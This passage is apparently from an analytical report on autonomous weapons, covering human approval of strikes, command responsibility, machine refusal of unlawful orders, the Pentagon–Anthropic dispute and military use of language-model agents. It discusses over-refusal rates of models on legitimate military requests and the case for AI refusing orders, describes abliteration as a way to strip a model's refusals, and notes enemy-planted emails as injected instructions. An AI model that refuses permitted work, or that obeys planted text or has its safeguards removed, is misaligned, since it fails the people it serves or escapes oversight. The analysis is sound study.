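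A rule that keeps a drone within its written orders protects people only as far as those orders specify. "Destroy the gun near the ridge road before 06:00" sets an area and a deadline. It includes no condition about a patrol or anyone else nearby, so a drone that detected unidentified people beside the gun could continue the attack without breaking any stated limit. If the order added "only if no unidentified people are within 300 metres", the same rule would stop the attack.

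Operator-supervised weapons must meet a stricter condition: an operator must be able to stop them even when they fail, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. This seems to mean that such a weapon cannot depend on a radio command alone. It would have to stop automatically when the link fails, or be limited to engagements so short or confined that little can go wrong in the meantime. This is an inference from the directive's wording, which doesn't specify a solution.

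"Terminate" also needs a definition for each weapon. A gun stops firing, but a loitering munition that breaks off its dive is still in the air with a warhead and little fuel, so engineers should decide before the flight where it would come down.

### Tanks that scatter before the swarm arrives

In Just Security's tank example, a swarm's attack begins as semi-autonomous because an operator selected a specific formation as the target. Twenty minutes later the formation has broken up, and the intended limits no longer match the battlefield.

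Suppose the operator selected ten tanks that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour across country. Twenty minutes after the reconnaissance aircraft saw them, each could be 10 kilometres away, so the area that might contain them is about 314 square kilometres. If five other tanks of the same model are in that area, a swarm that attacks any tank of that model could attack five that the operator never selected. Some of those might be friendly. Russia and Ukraine both use versions of the T-72, so recognising the model would not show which side a tank belongs to.

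The answer depends on how the swarm identifies each tank. If a reconnaissance drone has tracked every tank since the operator selected it and passes their positions to the swarm, all ten are still individually selected targets, even without the formation. If the drone lost sight of them, the swarm is relying on model and location. A model of tank is not a specific target group, and nobody has made clear whether a model inside a small area becomes one.

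Under terminate-or-ask, the swarm that has lost track of the tanks should call the operator or break off. The operator could look at the images and select the tanks again one by one. If jamming prevents the call, the swarm has to break off, and ten enemy tanks escape to fight later, possibly against troops who were relying on the strike.

A commander who foresees this can authorise attacks on any tank in a named valley until 06:30, after checking that no friendly armour will be there. The order may be lawful, but it would make the swarm an autonomous weapon for that mission, because the drones would select the individual targets. The Department of Defense makes its regional commanders responsible for ensuring that weapons exempt from senior review are not used outside the exemption without specific approval. A commander would therefore need that approval before using a swarm fielded as semi-autonomous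 in this way.

Defining the target as these ten vehicles can let other tanks escape, but it limits the attack to vehicles that a person has looked at and judged to be enemy. Nobody has examined the other five in this way. A broader order can also be safe, provided that somebody examines the valley instead of the individual vehicles.

### What to do when the link fails

Civilian drones usually return home or land when they lose contact. An armed drone has more options, and each can be the safest in some circumstances.

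| Behaviour on lost link | Cost to the mission | Danger to friendly troops | Danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The target survives | Troops who needed the strike lose it, and gunners may not expect the returning drone | Low near the target, but the enemy may go on firing at others |
| Hold and wait | Delay, and perhaps no fuel left to attack | The target keeps operating | The same, though the commander may regain control |
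| Finish an approved attack | Low if the target has stayed put | Anyone who arrived after approval | Anyone who arrived after approval |
| Keep searching for targets | Lowest, if the drone identifies targets well | High where friendly troops are nearby | High where civilians live |

Returning to base is the familiar choice, but at the river it leaves the gun firing. It may also bring an unannounced drone towards nervous air defence crews. Reports about Tower 22 suggest that crews used to letting such drones through can be surprised by a hostile one.

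Whether waiting is safer than striking depends on how long the jamming lasts. Suppose striking at once has a 2 percent chance of killing members of the patrol, and each minute that the gun fires has a 0.4 percent chance of killing somebody on the crossing. If the commander could confirm the patrol's position as soon as the link returned, waiting less than about five minutes would be less dangerous than striking immediately. If jamming in this sector normally lasts half an hour, waiting is more dangerous. Units could measure how long jamming usually lasts, since their radios already record when contact fails and returns.

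Letting a weapon finish an approved attack after it loses contact resembles common practice, because a person chose the target. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's June 2025 Operation Spiderweb selected the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could still adjust its flight, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate after losing its signal. This was close to the best case for continuing without a link, because the targets were aircraft parked on Russian airfields, which were hard to confuse with anything else and unlikely to move far in the last seconds.

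Searching for targets without a communications link is the most dangerous choice, and there are signs that it has happened. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites the Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who says that the ten drones in the one-off test near the front had no communications when they found and attacked their targets. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The apparent lack of an antenna is decent evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but it does not show whether the drone chose its own target or flew to one that a person had picked before launch.

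A drone's response to losing contact should probably change during the flight. Before the commander approves the strike, the drone has nothing to finish, so it should hold or return. After approval, it might finish the strike, as long as its sensors still support the facts behind the approval and the approval has not expired. An armed force that fixed one response for every mission would be deciding what to do about the crossing, the patrol and the farmer without knowing they were there.

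### Whether human approval protects people

Governments disagree about whether to require a person to approve each target. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that US and Russian delegations at UN talks in September 2026 secured the removal of draft rules requiring humans to verify AI-selected targets and the systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably". In Washington, by contrast, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

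In the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the directive does not require this. Horowitz notes that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did commit the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use.

Human approval matters only if the person approving can catch mistakes. Suppose one in ten proposed targets is wrong. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each can review 24 in an eight-hour shift. If careful review catches 90 percent of the errors, about 0.24 wrong targets get through per shift. At 20 seconds each, the officer can review 1,440. If hurried review catches only 10 percent of the errors, about 130 wrong targets get through. The officer reviews 60 times as many targets but mistakenly approves 540 times as many, even though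 a person reviewed every target in both cases. These catch rates are invented, but it is hard to see how an officer could catch the same share of errors in 20 seconds as in 20 minutes.

#### Experiments on trust in AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Participants had to identify aircraft as friend or foe, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

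People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. If soldiers respond in the same way, a short introductory course could make approvers worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the general public, with no training in aircraft recognition and no career or comrades at stake.

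Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task with more explicit stakes. Participants saw images briefly, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding on a simulated drone strike. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. However, they had almost nothing to go on except a brief memory of the image and the robot's opinion. A real approver who can replay the video has more reason to keep their own judgment.

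In a more recent medical experiment, Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with optional advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to criticise its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. That group's accuracy averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who got unaltered advice. The participants were qualified, worked in their own field and could ignore the advice, so some of the objections to the other two studies do not apply to this one. However, the study is small, and diagnosing a written case differs in many ways from approving a strike.

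#### Patriot crews

John Hawley's work on Patriot is less controlled but concerns real crews. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army asked him to investigate why operators had been so inattentive and trusting of the system. He traced the problem to the Army's decisions rather than to any one crew. The Army had automated Patriot's control functions without working out what was left for the operators to do, and then trained them mostly in drills.

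In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley argues that automation turned operators from controllers into supervisors, and that people are bad at watching a machine for hours to catch a rare mistake. A supervisor needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which takes more expertise than running it by routine. The Army made that expertise hard to build because it tended to move people on after a short time in a job. On this account, an operator at the console provides control only if he has the skill and information to disagree with the system.

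Hawley studied the system for decades, so his diagnosis deserves a lot of weight. But he had no comparison group of better-trained crews in the same war, and he was explaining failures that had already happened. His account fits the Tornado case well, but it fits the Gettysburg case less well because trusting the machine too much was not the problem there.

#### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most disputed reports about hurried approval come from Gaza. In *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system, Lavender, that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he would spend about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mostly to confirm the person was male. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by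 hand and found that about 10 percent were wrong.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and further military restrictions.

The 20-second figure is hard to interpret without knowing what review came before it. If an analyst had already spent an hour on the file, a commander's brief final look would be unremarkable. If the officers are right, those seconds were the main human check. Checking the target's sex could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman, so it would never catch a man mistaken for someone with a similar name. The review records are secret, so nobody outside the military can settle which account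 is accurate. The officers had direct experience but spoke anonymously, and written rules requiring independent examination do not show how often it happened.

US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire, which credits AI-assisted systems with helping to achieve that pace. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to decide on each one, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before. Defence Industry Europe reports that the US commander said AI sped up analysis while humans kept the final decision. Figures for the time spent on each target and the share that reviewers rejected would be more informative than this assurance.

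More time helps only if the approver has independent information to examine. If the screen showed "no friendly reports in the last 15 minutes", it would encourage the river commander to approve. He would probably stop within two seconds if it instead showed "patrol last reported 70 minutes ago, 200 metres from target", which would require no extra sensor.

### The human baseline

People also approve bad shots without any AI. Ramos gives the fullest recent account. His Ranger platoon was one of three that landed at night on a ridge in Afghanistan's Khost mountains to hunt fighters in a chain of camps. By the time he authorised the fire, the force had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Smoke from burning ammunition was drifting along the ridge, and he could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices.

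Ramos trusted his men's reports, and the fire went to the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call and immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He notes that he made the mistake despite having air support, radios, elite soldiers and decades of doctrine.

He argues that people should stay in charge on the ground because AI compares inputs with learned patterns, while a soldier infers intent from context. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing.

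He may well be right about the child. But his own mistake was about who was where, not about anyone's intentions, so the story is at least as strong an argument for having machines check human decisions as for the reverse. It is also a single case, chosen because it went wrong, so it cannot show how often an experienced platoon leader's judgement prevents friendly fire.

The US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 followed several failures. According to the military's investigation, an AC-130 gunship took off without the usual briefing, and an equipment failure in flight cut off its video and electronic messages. Afghan forces wanted a strike on a building held by the Taliban. The coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that fitted the description, which was a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières.

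A minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The hospital was on a no-strike list at headquarters, but nobody there noticed the match. Twelve minutes into the attack, which killed 42 people, the charity reached the US military by phone. The commanders took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

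A simple program would have matched the coordinates in well under a second. The case is a good argument for automated checks that can block an attack, and it shows why people under fire need a fast way to get a stop call to whoever is shooting.

### Who answers for the mistake

The US military disciplined 16 people over the attack on the Kunduz hospital but brought no criminal charges. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The law treats honest mistakes in war in roughly this way, so "command responsibility" covers less than the phrase suggests.

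In international criminal law, command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes that subordinates commit if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so if it kills the patrol because of a classifier error and no human did anything criminal, the commander is not liable under this doctrine.

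The people involved still answer for their own decisions. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care. A commander who sent a swarm into a valley without asking whether friendly troops were there could face punishment for that choice, whatever the software did afterwards. Courts judge such choices on what the person knew or should reasonably have found out at the time. The precedent is the post-war trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he believed Soviet troops were close behind him. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him.

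That standard is fair to an approver who had little time, but it can leave nobody responsible if the officer relied on the software's recommendation, the developer met the specification, and the general who set the pace never saw the target. In other cases, the approver may be blamed for a failure in an automated system over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position.

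The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to exercise command responsibility for AI recommendations that "they neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit. It adds that Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard yet. In a coalition, an ally may supply the targeting system, but the Australian officer still answers to Australian law.

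Horowitz is right that there is always an accountable human, in the sense that somebody authorised the weapon. Whether blaming that person is fair or useful depends on what he could have found out. If the display hid the age of the patrol's last report, disciplining the officer who approved the strike would not change what the next officer sees.

In June 2026, Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon how its updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, including mistakes that begin with "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026). He was right to include these, because the human approver is most vulnerable to such mistakes. A House proposal would go further by requiring guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls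 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Guidelines on human approval could require a record of what the approver saw, how long they had, who set that limit and whether they could realistically have refused. If a check takes 20 minutes and a headquarters allows only 90 seconds, the commander who set that limit should answer for most of the errors a proper check would have caught.

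## Unlawful orders and limits set by the model's maker

An order can come from the right commander, have a valid signature and still be a crime. A drone that checked only the sender's authority would obey it. Soldiers have a duty to refuse such orders. Companies that make language models have also begun to set their own limits, which commanders did not ask for and cannot always lift.

### When soldiers must refuse

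Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, which anyone of ordinary sense would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Many orders are harder to judge. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one risks punishment if it turns out to be lawful. But a soldier who obeys cannot use the order as a defence if he knew the act was unlawful, or if an ordinary person would have known.

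In October 1956 Israeli border police had orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew on Arab villages. The curfew began while many villagers were at work and unaware of it. In Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly 50 people, most of them on their way home. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same orders but let the workers through. An Israeli military court convicted eight men and said a manifestly unlawful order is like one with a black flag flying above it.

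The duty to refuse covers orders so plainly unlawful that nobody needs a lawyer to recognize them. It does not require a private to work out whether a strike is proportionate, which makes it a more realistic model for software than the whole law of war. The law puts no such duty on a drone, so it is up to the people who design and buy drones to decide whether to build one in.

### The case for machines that refuse

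*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve the person it works for but refuse to break those laws.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue in part that criminal law works on people through fear of punishment, which an AI agent need not have. An official who wants something illegal done today must find people willing to do it, and they may refuse because they could go to prison. If software replaces them, the law has to work through the software's design. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that language models can read laws in ordinary language, so programmers no longer have to translate each statute into code. That removes one obstacle to Arkin's ethical governor, though the models in *WARBENCH* still made legal mistakes,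 especially about proportionality.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply a similar argument to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader whose army consisted of obedient machines would not have this problem. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. They want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI assistance with coups, and to make sure no single person controls enough military AI to carry one out.

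Soldiers' refusal works as a check partly because soldiers differ. Suppose a general orders 100 units to fire on a crowd, and each unit independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If 100 drones run the same software and receive the same order, they will probably all refuse or all fire. A built-in refusal could therefore be a much stronger check than soldiers provide, since every drone would stop at once, but if it failed, every drone would probably fire. Buying software from several suppliers would restore some variety.

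Coups are also difficult for an agent that follows the law, because both sides usually claim to be the lawful government. A drone told that the president has been legally removed would have to decide which court or parliament to believe. It could more easily apply a rule that does not depend on which side is lawful, such as never firing on unarmed crowds.

### The case against

A machine that refuses a lawful order can get people killed. If the river drone misread a tarpaulin as a hospital marking and turned back, the gun would go on shelling the crossing.

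Such mistakes could easily outnumber correct refusals. Suppose one order in 1,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the software refuses 95 percent of those but also 1 percent of lawful orders. In 1,000 orders it would refuse about 11, and ten of those refusals would be wrong. A classifier looking for a few hostile aircraft can produce mostly false alarms for the same reason. In a massacre or a coup, unlawful orders would be common, so most refusals would be right. But designers have to set the software before they know which situation it will be used in.

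An enemy might also provoke refusals deliberately. Fighters already shelter near hospitals and among civilians because attackers hold back there. If a machine always refused to attack when it detected a particular sign, enemies would have more reason to use that sign.

The remaining objection is that the person who decides which orders the software treats as manifestly unlawful may be a programmer whom no voter or commander chose. A soldier who refuses an order must defend his decision before a court that can rule against him, whereas the programmer may never learn that the software refused one. The objection is weaker if the military's own lawyers write the list of unlawful orders and commanders see it before the mission, although the government would then be setting its own limits. A legislature or an outside body could approve the list instead.

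It seems worth building in a narrow duty to refuse acts such as firing on people whom the system itself has identified as prisoners. The case is weak for letting a system veto an attack because it judges the attack disproportionate, since evidence that its judgement is reliable is weakest there.

### Refusing, asking, reporting and logging

Designers have other options when software finds an order suspicious.

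| Response | If the order is a crime | If the machine has misjudged a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The machine takes no part | The mission fails, and people who needed it may die |
| Ask for confirmation | It helps only if someone other than the sender must answer | The attack is late |
| Report upward and carry on | A superior may stop it in time | A superior loses a few minutes |
| Log and carry on | Nobody stops it, but investigators may have evidence | Almost no cost |

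With the invented figures above, refusing outright would lose ten lawful missions in every 1,000. If each request for confirmation took two minutes, asking would delay those ten by 20 minutes in total. So asking is usually better when the link works and the legality is in doubt. Asking does little to stop a commander who intends a crime, because he will confirm the order. To guard against that, a second officer outside his control, such as a legal adviser, would also have to answer. If jamming cuts the link, a machine that must wait for an answer will not act, which has the same effect as refusing.

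Reporting up the chain of command fails when the order came from the top. Logging helps only if the log survives and courts later use it. Those assumptions are poor in a coup but usually reasonable in most armies.

### The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought in public over limits set by the company rather than by the law or a commander. The fullest primary account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

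US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

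That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to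 national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban on contractors.

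The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, who had also been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The next day, the department ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

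### What each side argued

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company adding its own limits on how a country fights gains a share in military decisions without answering to voters. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for those decisions, the Pentagon argues, and Congress and the courts set the limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

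Commanders also need to know before a mission whether their software will work. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, this strongly supports the department's position, because a commander with a jammed radio and two minutes to save a convoy could not make that call. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the chain of decisions beyond its usage policies.

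Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Setting such a limit is like a missile maker stating the temperature above which its missile may misfire, which nobody considers improper. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use can still do serious harm.

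He also denied wanting a veto. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

"Any lawful use" is an especially broad term for weapons, because US policy bans none of the three levels of autonomy. The department's review process would have to catch an unreliable model (see the section on review and testing). The supplier's limit matters mainly when that process works badly, and it then protects soldiers as well as civilians. The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for the two prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who should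 decide, which matters most if the department's intentions change.

The limits were not technically enforced, and the district court found that they were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded risk scores, but the company could not read them and the software could not intervene. The department had a log but no refusal mechanism for these two limits, though Claude's training could still lead it to refuse particular requests.

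### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation challenged there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

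Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms was not such a risk. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. Lin answered that many other suppliers could do the same. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

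On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The statute behind it covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary and authorised, as reported in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

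Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The rulings can stand together because the statutes differ, but the second is awkward for law-following AI. Every maker of a language model trains it to do some things and not others, so under that ruling a supplier that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders might also be "manipulating" it. The department would still have to find a national security risk, and it could avoid the problem by asking for the refusals in the contract. A supplier that added them without being asked would have less protection.

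Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

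Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record. The same report says the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks broke down.

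### Terms other laboratories accepted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes but rules out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also reportedly accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified work.

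OpenAI's condition resembles Anthropic's limit, but the government's own rules determine what it prohibits. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each engagement, so the condition may exclude little. OpenAI says the contract requires use to comply with the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, even if they later change. If so, loosening the directive would not by itself allow more.

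OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its safety software. Amodei, who headed a competitor that had just lost its government business, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. Nobody has published a test of how the software performs on military work.

### How often language models refuse military requests

Published refusal rates vary enormously with the questions asked. *ARMOR 2025* put a little over 500 questions about military law and doctrine to 20 models. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine of them, or 1.7 percent, and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six, or 1.1 percent. Refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how to handle detainees. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 93.1 percent accuracy and Qwen 82.4 percent, so most of their failures must have been wrong answers rather than refusals.

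*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a team adapting a model for military use. The team wrote legitimate military queries meant to provoke refusals. It then took a military version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and applied abliteration, a technique that edits a model's internal weights to suppress the pattern behind refusals. Refusals fell by 66.5 percentage points, so the model must have refused at least that share of the queries beforehand.

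The edit reduced performance on other military tasks by 2 percent on average. Raising the answer rate to the high 90s reduced it by 10 to 30 percent, which the team considered unacceptable. The team recommends building military models from scratch instead. That advice serves the interests of a developer of military models, but the measured losses support it.

Neither benchmark measures the rate a staff officer would see in ordinary work, because one tested knowledge of the rules and the other set out to find problems. The court record adds a few real cases. Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon. Claude also refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and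 Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court counted past refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them.

These tests also leave out orders that a model should refuse. Abliteration targets refusals in general, so an edited model may be more willing to answer a question about artillery ranges but also more willing to help plan a massacre. A military that wants only the first effect should measure how often the model refuses each kind of request, before and after the edit.

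### Law, command and supplier

A limit on the drone at the river could come from the law, a commander or the company that made its software. If the limit conflicts with the mission, the right response depends on where the limit came from.

If the gun's crew has surrendered, the law forbids the attack and no commander can authorise it, so the mission has to change. Because the drone may be wrong about the surrender, a person should check when there is time. That person should decide only whether the crew has surrendered, not whether the gun is important enough to attack anyway.

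By contrast, a commander can lift a limit he has set, as long as the resulting action is lawful. Suppose the brigade commander has banned strikes within 300 metres of the ridge road to keep it open for the convoy, and the gun moves there. The drone should ask him, or someone he has authorised to lift the ban, whether it may strike. If it cannot reach either of them, it should obey the ban.

If the supplier's limit exists only in a contract, the drone attacks as ordered and lawyers argue about it afterwards. If the limit is trained into the model, the software may stop during the mission, and neither the captain nor the brigade commander can lift the limit. They can only switch to other software or do the work by hand. A supplier may have good reasons for such a limit, but the buyer needs to know about it before the purchase, and the crew before take-off.

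An operator told only that the system cannot help does not know whether to call off the attack, radio the brigade or open another program. Arkin's governor reported which rule had blocked an attack. A language model would need to report this reliably too, including when the rule came from its maker.

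## How language-model agents handle missions and limits

An AI agent that accepts a mission and then exceeds its authority may not alert the commander that something is wrong, whereas a refusal would. Agents built on language models can exceed their authority unnoticed because they plan, use other software and act on the results over many steps, often with nobody watching each one.

### Where agents enter military work

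The Pentagon launched its Agent Network on 25 June 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will analyse operational data, recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that staff now coordinate by hand. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. People keep authority over targets, and the department has promised rigorous testing.

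At the river, such an agent might offer the captain three ways to silence the gun. If it had overlooked the patrol, all three could be dangerous, and the captain would not be able to see that from the list.

Agents may also help with longer-range plans. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. Tadross and Jonker wrote it for Scale AI, which is developing such systems, and the passage describes a goal more than a proven product.

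Agents in cyber operations can carry out an attack as well as propose one. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October that people check all of the agents' work for now, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command decides task by task what to let agents do alone. But it is also planning an attack tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

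The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also holds commanders responsible for following the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use, NDTV reports.

### Whose instructions a model follows

A language model receives its orders as text, which can come from several people. Developers therefore train models to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls this ranking a "chain of command". In a planning tool at the river, it might look like this:

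| Source, highest first | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System: the maker's own rules | OpenAI | Never help to build a biological weapon |
| Developer: standing instructions for one application | The contractor or unit that built the tool | Every plan must comply with the current ROE |
| User: requests | The officer at the keyboard | Plan a strike on the gun before 06:00 |
| Text the model reads as it works | Anyone, including the enemy | An email claiming to authorise strikes in the town |

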